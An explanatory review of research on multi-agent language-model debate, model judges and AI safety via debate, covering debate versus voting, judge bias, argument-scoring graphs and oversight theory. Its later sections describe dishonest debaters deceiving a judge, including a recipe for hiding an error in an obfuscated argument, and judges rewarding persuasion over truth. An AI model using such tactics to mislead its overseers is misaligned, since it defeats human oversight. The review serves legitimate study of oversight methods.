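A debate produces several answers to the same question. Taking the majority of several independent answers improves accuracy even without debate, so any test of debate needs a baseline vote that uses a similar amount of compute. In most such tests, models read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote, with no judge. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on voting by convention, without systematically comparing it to other ways of ending a debate.

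Huang and colleagues ran one of these comparisons on GSM8K with GPT-3.5. Three copies of the model exchanged answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) repeated the test with small models, again using nine responses per method. Debate beat a single answer on most tasks but had no advantage over the vote. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting at a matched budget, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

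In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), voting used fewer model responses than debate. Five copies of a model each answered a question, and the vote counted only those five answers. In debate, the copies then exchanged answers for two or more rounds, which takes at least fifteen responses in total. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, the best form of debate averaged 73.8% and a single model averaged 72.1%. Voting's lead came from two arithmetic tests, and the same form of debate was about one point ahead on the other five benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting led on those five as well.

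Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each debater attaches a weight to every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every debater who gave it, including itself. Suppose three debaters each start with a weight of 2 on the correct answer and 1 on a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 2/3. On average, two of the three answers will be correct, so the average weights become 4 and 2:

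probability of a correct answer = 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3

A single debate may move the group towards the truth or away from it, but the average effect is zero. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Voting improves the odds, because a majority of the three first answers is correct with probability (2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27, or about 74%.

The calculation counts each answer as a vote and ignores the reasons behind it. Debaters who could tell a good argument from a bad one would move towards the truth more often than away from it, so the gains and losses would no longer cancel. The proof therefore assumes that debaters lack this ability, which debate is supposed to use. The experiments suggest that these small models had little of it, since the debaters' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

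The proof also doesn't cover a judge who reads the arguments and picks a side. Another experiment suggests how much a reliable judge might add. Choi and colleagues let any debater that reached the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate, which requires knowing the answer in advance. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy in five-round debates rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the accuracy from voting.

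### The judged loop, tested again

Two later studies ran Liang and colleagues' system, including its judge, on standard benchmarks. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) compared five debate methods at about six model calls each. Across 36 combinations of four models and nine benchmarks, the judged system never did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.9% with the judged debate and 72.9% without it. The system corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones.

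*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the debate loop on five models and seven text benchmarks. The table compares its average accuracy with that of a direct answer, a vote among five answers, and a method in which three models exchange answers without opposing roles.

| Model | Direct answer | Vote of five | Exchange of answers | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
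| InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

The judged debate came last with every model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the conflicting arguments that forced opposition creates. They also observe that in debate methods generally, the step that produces the final answer often misses valid reasoning already in the transcript. If that happened here, the judge failed at its central task. But the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect, and some of the largest losses, such as Qwen2.5-7B's fall from 75.0% to 40.6% on MATH, may have more to do with small models playing their roles poorly. Testing different judges on the same transcripts would show how much of the loss comes from the judge.

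The original and later results may differ because of how often the first answer was right. On Liang and colleagues' puzzles, it was usually wrong. GPT-4o-mini answers about 83% of CommonSenseQA questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning, so a negative side that must disagree will mostly attack correct answers, and it will do harm if the judge sometimes believes it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

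Using different models as debaters has more support, though again mostly from debates without a judge. Zhang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B and raised one exchange-and-vote method's average score on nine benchmarks to 76.7%, compared with a mean of 72.5% for the two models' step-by-step answers. But GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0%, so a user who knew which model was better would have gained nothing by mixing them. They left the judged system out of this experiment because it had performed so poorly.

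Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a method similar to judged debate. One model quotes evidence for or against a claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. An auditor then assesses each quotation without seeing which side it came from, and a program derives the verdict by a fixed rule. On 300 claims, a single judge with 9 billion parameters gave 186 correct verdicts, and a vote of five readings by the same model gave 196. The system with opposing roles gave only 153 to 164, because it reached no verdict on almost half the claims. Using its verdict where it reached one and the single judge's verdict otherwise gave 195, with about as much computation as the vote.

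In the fact-checking system, the outcome depended on which model served as auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the evidence. Liang and colleagues found the reverse for translation. Every role in the fact-checking system had the same evidence, so the proposers could add little that the auditor couldn't find itself.

### Scale AI's checker

In 2025, Scale AI, a company that sells training data, described a commercial use of judged debate. Its customers buy difficult problems with answers written by experts, and some of these answers are wrong. To check an answer, two models first solve the problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, they debate, and a third model decides whether the expert was right.

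On Scale's most advanced dataset, the share of wrong answers that the checker caught rose from 23% to 82%. A single model scored the 23% by checking each answer in one call, with the largest reasoning budget it allowed. Scale ran commercial and open models on different datasets, and its largest gain with commercial models was 35 percentage points. The 59-point rise therefore presumably came from the open models, with Magistral Small and Qwen 3 32B as debaters and a version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters as judge.

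The debate also flagged more correct answers as wrong, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests. Scale considers this tradeoff worthwhile, but its test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When errors are rarer, each additional error caught comes with more false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the debate would catch 59 more errors than the single model, and a 29-point rise in false alarms would mean flagging 261 more correct answers.

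A single call is also a weak baseline for a system that uses three models and several calls. Scale didn't compare the debate with a vote, or with flagging every answer the two solvers disagreed on. The improvement could come from having two different models solve the problem, from flagging more answers, or from the debate itself.

Scale measured all of this itself, on partly private data. It also reports that the share of items the final human reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1% after it added the checker to its production process. In another trial, experts received the system's objections while they were still writing. Only 15% engaged with them, and 87% of that group changed a wrong answer to the right one.

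## Judges that score the arguments themselves

In the debate loop, the judge had to pick the correct answer, though it sometimes justified its choice by calling one side more convincing. Other systems score the quality of the arguments directly. In some, a model scores whole speeches or debates against written criteria. In others, a model scores each argument separately and a formula determines the verdict.

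### Scoring debate speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues tested whether language models score speeches the way people do. They used 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words, on 76 topics such as "We should further exploit genetic engineering". IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a system it built to debate people. Expert human debaters recorded 152 of them. Project Debater and simpler programs produced the rest, sometimes by stringing together arguments that people had written.

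Fifteen annotators read each speech and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its topic. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models almost the same instructions and compared the scores in two ways.

- Weighted kappa measures how closely two raters' scores match, beyond what chance would produce. The researchers took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one of the two with a model, and checked whether agreement fell.
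- Kendall's tau measures whether a model puts the speeches in the same order as the average of the fifteen human ratings.

A model judge can rank speeches in the same order as people do but still give them different scores. If people give three speeches 3, 4 and 5 and the model gives them 1, 2 and 3, every score from the model is two points lower.

Several models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5-72B exceeded that level of agreement. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse on both measures. More capable models did not always do better, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than several less advanced models.

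The stronger judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches written by machines. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, close to the score people gave them. It gave speeches from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because the mean of fifteen people's scores is seldom extreme. Still, a model and a person could pick the same winner in a debate but score the margin very differently, which matters if a system uses the scores and not just the ranking.

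High agreement with people also doesn't show which qualities affected the judge's scores, because each speech received a single score covering relevance, style, factuality and strength of argument. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five judges rated these above the human experts' speeches. But the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote orderly paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. One judge, Llama-3.3-70B, most often cited coherence and clarity to explain its scores for GPT-4.1. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so the judges may have rewarded better organisation more than better reasons.

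The speeches were all opening speeches, with no opponent to answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can tell a good rebuttal from a bad one.

### Advocates, a judge and a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system that does include opponents. The system uses three roles to decide which of two answers to a question is better.

- Advocates each defend one answer. Their prompt tells them to be fierce and to use rhetoric and persuasion.
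- A judge scores each side's defence from 1 to 20 on relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, reasoning and response to the opponent's points. It also tells the advocates how to improve.
- Five jurors read the transcript, which doesn't identify the advocates, and vote independently. They are copies of one model with different personas, such as a retired professor of ethics or a technology entrepreneur.

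In the quick version, three advocates defend each answer at the same time, and a model merges their defences into one. In the slow version, a single advocate for each answer argues for up to five rounds. The debate ends early if the gap between the judge's scores stabilises or the computing budget runs out. The jurors decide the verdict by majority vote, and the judge's scores break ties. The six criteria therefore affect most verdicts only indirectly, through the scores and feedback that the jurors read.

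Harrasse and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo in every role and measured how often the system preferred the same answer as people. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, a single judge without a debate agreed with people 72.5% of the time. The quick version agreed 85.1% of the time and the slow version 86.3%, using about 3.6 and 5.5 times as many tokens as the single judge. With Llama-3-70B in every role, the quick version raised agreement less, from 68.3% to 73.9%.

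To measure position bias, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. The table shows the effect of the jury on both measures.

| Jury | Agreement with people | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from having five jurors, and personas add a smaller amount. The debate's contribution is unclear because one juror without a persona agrees with people exactly as often as the single judge who heard no debate. Either the debate didn't help a lone juror, or this row is the single judge under another name. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a jury of five that reads the two answers and no arguments. Harrasse and colleagues also claim that D3 reduces the preference for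 longer text and for the judge's own model family, but they give figures only for position bias.

They also argue mathematically for using several advocates. They assume that defences of the better answer tend to score higher and that only the best-scoring defence on each side counts, and conclude that extra advocates widen the expected score gap between the two sides.

The gap can also shrink, because extra advocates give the worse answer more chances of getting a high-scoring defence. Suppose a defence of the better answer scores 100 nine times in ten and 50 otherwise, while a defence of the worse answer scores 100 half the time and 50 otherwise. With one advocate per side, the average scores are 95 and 75, a gap of 20 points. With three advocates per side and only each side's best score counted, the worse answer misses 100 only if all three defences do, which happens one time in eight.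 The averages rise to 99.95 and 93.75, and the gap falls to 6.2 points.

### Whether stated criteria bind the judge

A list of criteria helps only if the judge applies it. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have adopted model judges faster than they have tested them. It cites work by Hu and colleagues in which models often followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. The models also mixed up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. The paper also cites Feuer and colleagues, who found that judges weighted the criteria unequally.

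Human experts seem to have a milder version of the same problem, since their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlate closely. Researchers add to the confusion by changing the definitions. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three studies that had models rate the fluency of summaries from SummEval, a benchmark with human ratings. SummEval's instructions to annotators were to consider whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. One study used its own definition, another had none, and the third used the original but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a word for a speech disorder. A model may therefore disagree with the human ratings because it received different instructions.

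Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for a more basic failure: a judge changing its standard from one comparison to the next. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. They measured the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking, even if its verdict on each pair is the same in both orders.

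Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of thirteen judges, judged each pair of answers in both orders. Its verdicts conflicted on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when all six came from the same model. Human verdicts conflicted on 33% of a sample of the harder pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreements between people.

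Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges were choosing their criteria to suit each pair of answers. They had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. This lowered the first measure of inconsistency by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. These reductions support their explanation, but more than four fifths of the inconsistency remained, so either the judge interpreted its rubric differently for different pairs or something else caused most of the problem.

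A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, one that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures. The more consistent judges also tended to make fewer errors on questions with known preferences (rank correlation of about 0.88), but that comparison is between different models and doesn't show that making one model more consistent makes it more accurate.

Discussion among judges often made their verdicts less consistent. Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, in which copies of one model take on personas and discuss the answers before scoring them. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of conflicting verdicts rose from 13% to 33% on the easy pairs and from 39% to 65% on the hard ones. With Qwen3-30B, it rose on the easy pairs but fell from 65% to 52% on the hard ones. Combining the verdicts of three different models was slightly more consistent than using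 the best of the three alone. D3's jurors vote without consulting each other, which may be why adding them helped.

### Persuasive arguments and highly rated ones

If a judge rewards argument quality, the arguments that win debates should also be the ones a careful reader rates highly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a case where the winning arguments were not the ones rated highly.

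Carro and colleagues chose subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers dropped any question if rephrasing it changed a model's answer, which left 145 of the original 300. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and the researchers describe their measure of it as relatively weak.

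The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both positions on every question. All four models did better when defending the position they had chosen beforehand.

GPT-5-chat rated the arguments by comparing pairs that the same model had written about the same question, one for that model's own position and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often chose the arguments against the model's own position, and for all four models it rated them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

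Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe may take more effort and produce more elaborate text, as lying does in people. They caution that it is unclear how far findings about people apply to language models.

The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. In the simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same position, whichever model defended it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually shared the debaters' views, a debater defending its own view would usually be defending the judge's too, and could win without arguing better. A debater on the unpopular side would need more evidence and more rebuttals, and could lose even with the better argument.

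When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in all but one pairing of models. Winning therefore reflected which position a debater defended and when it spoke, as well as its arguments.

The contrast between winning and being rated highly could also come from differences between the judges and in what they read. Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates and decided the winners, while GPT-5-chat rated isolated arguments. Giving both tasks to both models would show how much of the contrast remains when the same model does both. Even then, neither the verdicts nor the ratings could show which judge was closer to the truth, because the questions had no correct answers.

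### Computing the verdict from a graph

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents ArgLLM, a four-step method that uses a formula to decide whether a claim is true.

1. A language model writes an argument supporting the claim and another attacking it. It can go on to write arguments for and against each of these, which produces a branching tree.
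2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which represents its strength before anyone has answered it.
3. A formula works inwards from the ends of the branches, adjusting each argument's strength for the arguments that support and attack it, until it reaches the claim.
4. The system calls the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

The formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the attacks on a claim into a single number. If their strengths are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the combined attack is

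*a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

The combined support, *s*, comes from the supporting arguments in the same way. If the claim has a base score of *b*, its final strength is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*), if the support is at least as strong as the attack

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*), if the attack is stronger

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument at 0.8 and one attacking argument at 0.6. The support is stronger by 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system labels it true. Now suppose someone rewrites the attack more fluently without adding a reason, and the model raises its score to 0.9. The attack is now stronger by 0.1, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the system labels it false.

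DF-QuAD works only with numbers, so wording can't influence it directly. But a language model assigns those numbers, and model judges often score familiar wording higher. If the base scores have that bias, the formula will pass it on to the verdict.

A rebuttal can weaken the rewritten attack. If the rebuttal has a strength of 0.5, the attack's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The support is then 0.35 stronger than the attack, and the claim's strength rises to 0.675. This happens only if the model generates the rebuttal and gives it a high enough score.

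Repetition can also change the verdict. If the original example had two attacks at 0.6 instead of one, their combined strength would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. That exceeds the support of 0.8, so the claim would fall to 0.48. This is reasonable if the attacks are independent reasons, but if the second merely restates the first, the formula counts one reason twice.

Users can inspect every step after the scoring. A user who disagrees can change a score or add a counterargument and see how the verdict changes, which is what Freedman and colleagues mean by "contestable". *ArgLLM-App* (2026) turns the approach into an interactive system. The graph also faithfully explains the verdict, which is calculated from the scores, but it doesn't explain the scores themselves.

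A claim's base score can matter more than the arguments. Freedman and colleagues give the example "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", with support at 0.85, an attack at 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, arguments with these scores produce 0.75 only if the claim's base score was about 0.71, which would have passed the threshold without any arguments. Starting every claim at 0.5 avoids this but discards any prior information the model has about the claim.

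### How accurate the graphs are

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on claims adapted from three question sets on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning, and medicine. They compared it with two ways of asking the model directly and with step-by-step reasoning. ArgLLM was about as accurate as these methods, so the benefit the researchers claim is that people can inspect and correct its verdicts.

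In ArgLLM, the same model writes the arguments and scores them. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separated the two roles in *MArgE*. Three small open models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) wrote arguments for and against each claim, and GPT-4o mini scored them for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. GPT-4o mini chose from seven labels ranging from "certain" to "uncertain", which the system converted into numbers. The researchers also tried merging arguments that a text-similarity program flagged as nearly the same, which reduces double counting.

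Ng and colleagues used the same three sources of claims, with 250 true and 250 false claims in each test set. They report significantly higher accuracy than the single models, GPT-4o mini by itself and earlier ArgLLMs. In one example, GPT-4o mini's own reasoning led to the wrong verdict on a claim about how many Americans go to college. When it scored the other models' arguments instead, the formula gave the claim a strength of 0.837, which led to the right verdict.

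MArgE also beat debates in the style of Khan and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Since GPT-4o mini had a deciding role in both, this suggests that scoring short arguments one at a time may suit it better than reading a whole transcript. But each debate also had two debaters instead of three, and one of them always had to defend the wrong answer. In MArgE, each model chose how many arguments to write, up to three at each point, and which side each one supported. Three models that all thought a claim was true could fill the graph with support, so the graph also reflected their opinions. A vote among ArgLLMs built from the same three models did worse, which makes it less likely that these opinions explain the whole gain.

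Scoring factuality brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because GPT-4o mini has to judge whether each argument is true, largely from what it learned in training. This may be easier than judging the whole claim, and the model gave very low scores to some obviously invented arguments. A false but plausible argument could still receive a high score, though. Ng and colleagues suggest that their system could resist debaters who try to mislead it, but they leave testing this to future work.

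### Convincing and correct

The difference between arguing well and being right is clearest in a system that ranks language models by debate. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had nine models debate 25 open-ended questions, such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and a model had to win both debates to win the question. GPT-4 judged the debates, using instructions that listed factors such as factuality, use of evidence, logical consistency, clarity and persuasiveness.

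The resulting ranking was close to human voters' ranking on Chatbot Arena. Based on the reported distance between them, the two rankings order only 3 of the 36 pairs of models differently. Three students each judged 50 of the debates and agreed with GPT-4 81.3% of the time.

Moniri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the main reason behind each verdict. It most often chose clarity or coherence, although factuality was one of the options. A judge's stated reason may not be its real one, but a model can assess clarity and coherence from the text alone, whereas checking a fact requires some knowledge of the subject.

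Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that can't check the facts will favour the model that is better at *convincing* it that an argument is factual. Swapping sides keeps the contest fair to both models but doesn't correct this, because the more convincing model keeps its advantage on either side. The researchers accept the limitation for everyday chatbots because they consider persuasiveness the key quality users look for. They add that human voters on Chatbot Arena may also choose the more convincing reply over the more factual one. If both rankings rewarded persuasion, we would expect them to match closely, so the close match between them can't show that either rewarded truth.

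## The 2018 proposal to supervise AI by debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) of OpenAI proposed a way for people to judge a dispute without checking every fact in it. Two equally capable models argue until their dispute comes down to a single claim, and the judge has to check only that claim. The researchers wanted a training signal for AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to assess directly.

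### The game

1. Both debaters receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss.

The debaters would learn through self-play, as Go programs have done, with a model competing against a copy of itself and adjusting to win more often. People would judge only some of the training debates, and a model trained on their verdicts would judge the rest. After training, the debating model could answer questions without a debate. The proposal doesn't require either debater to defend a wrong answer, unlike the experiments that assign each side an answer.

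In the researchers' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns, and the judge has to assess only one fact about passports.

A full comparison would cover Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers, the time of year and other destinations such as Hawaii. The judge can ignore all of this because Alice had every reason to choose her best objection. If Bob can answer it, her weaker objections wouldn't have won her the debate either. A single exchange between strong debaters is therefore evidence about all the exchanges they could have had. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a game of Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's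 moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

The shortcut requires unusual rules. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the others look convincing. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unintuitive and to keep believing a moving argument after the opponent has shown that a different one is misleading.

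### Lying and refuting

The proposal depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Training rewards the debater that wins, so the models learn to be honest if an honest debater can usually expose a false claim. If false claims are easier to defend than to expose, the same training teaches the models to lie, and stronger debaters mislead the judge more effectively. Irving and colleagues regard the premise as an empirical question to be settled separately for each kind of debate.

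One worry in the 2018 proposal is belief bias, the human form of the content effect. A judge may already believe Alice's false opening statement, and Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The suggested remedies are to take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who do well on tests of judgment, or use debate only for questions that people judge reliably.

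Narrowing the dispute could also help, because a judge can sometimes check an inference without understanding its subject. In another example, debaters disagree about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. They eventually agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor" and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique, but they disagree about whether the object is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that it must be unique, given what the debaters have agreed. The judge is then assessing only whether the conclusion follows, and the unfamiliar terms leave little basis for deciding by how plausible the claims sound.

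### What the theorem promises

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time takes the place of the human judge. For a question *n* symbols long, the algorithm takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number.

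This judge can answer the questions in a class called P alone. If a model supplies an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. Letting an opponent object extends the range of questions again, as does each further turn. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the range extends to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right verdict if both debaters play optimally.

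Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Asked to split her count between the two halves of the range, she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob keeps challenging the wrong count until Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and whether 15 is prime.

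Each challenge halves the range, so for numbers up to 2ⁿ, Bob needs only *n* challenges. For numbers of up to 300 digits, he needs about a thousand.

The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in its small task and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the correct counts to choose the right half each time, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes exponential time. They say their complexity arguments are "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

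### Six pixels of a digit

The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move, which made their play close to optimal.

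| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar free to change digit | Honest debater wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures measure different tasks. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the judge chose only between the two digits under debate. That is easier, although the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. The version in which the liar could change digits is more comparable to the random-pixel test, because the judge again chose among all ten. In that version, debate added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

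OpenAI's summary of the work suggests this result occurred because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. This is the premise about lying, applied to images. It held less well for some digits, since debaters could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to the black areas where an 8 would have been white.

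The experiment used no language, so it left out most of what makes judging an argument difficult. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't invent one, whereas a debater using words can state a falsehood. The game also had no equivalent of fluent wording, an invalid inference or a conclusion the judge already believes.

OpenAI staff also played an informal version with language, in which two people argued before a judge over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could say anything but could reveal only one pixel, which was guaranteed to be genuine. The honest player usually won. If Alice truthfully said that a spot was the cat's green eye and Bob called it a blade of grass, Alice could ask why there was no green above or below it. The liar had to invent an explanation for every detail like this. The staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions,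 so that the liar had a chance.

### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, such as ones involving icebergs and a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error but no sign of where it was. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

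They illustrate it with RSA-2048, the product of two primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to find them. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says no and claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without being able to factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the problem recurs.

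In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half to challenge because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

The judge can't solve the problem by taking the honest debater's word that the argument contains an error, because a dishonest debater can say the same of a long, correct argument without naming the faulty step. Accepting such objections would make sound arguments lose, while ignoring them would let obfuscated ones win. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If only one step in 1,000 is wrong, a few randomly chosen steps will usually all be correct, so the false argument will pass the check just as a true one would.

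Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through the RSA example, because a proof about a quick test looks very different from a search for factors. They found no such difference in the physics debates. In their general recipe for obfuscation, the dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

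Barnes and Christiano had already dealt with simpler tricks, such as a debater changing the meaning of a statement later. They let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. This procedure, called cross-examination, exposes a debater who is hiding something, but it can't reveal an error that the dishonest debater can't locate either.

### Writing out the whole argument

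Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by forbidding the proposer to leave anything out.

1. The proposer writes out every step of the argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong, or accepts the argument.
3. The judge checks only the named step.

The critic can now find an error by reading the steps and predicting what a person would say about each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater needs little more computation than carrying out the steps would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

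People don't always agree, so another version lets the proposer give a probability. Suppose the proposer is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because it predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the methods. If the critic objects, human raters assess the study. The proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

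Small errors in these predictions can add up. If an argument has 1,000 steps, shifting every probability by a thousandth could change the conclusion completely. The proof therefore requires that small shifts in human judgment have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The number of human judgments needed then depends on the size of that effect, not on the length of the argument. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

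The guarantee requires a complete argument that people could check and that is short enough for the debaters to write. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which discusses the paper, explains why there may be no such argument. A model may have learned a shortcut from its entire training data, and justifying it in steps a person could judge might take an argument as long as those data.

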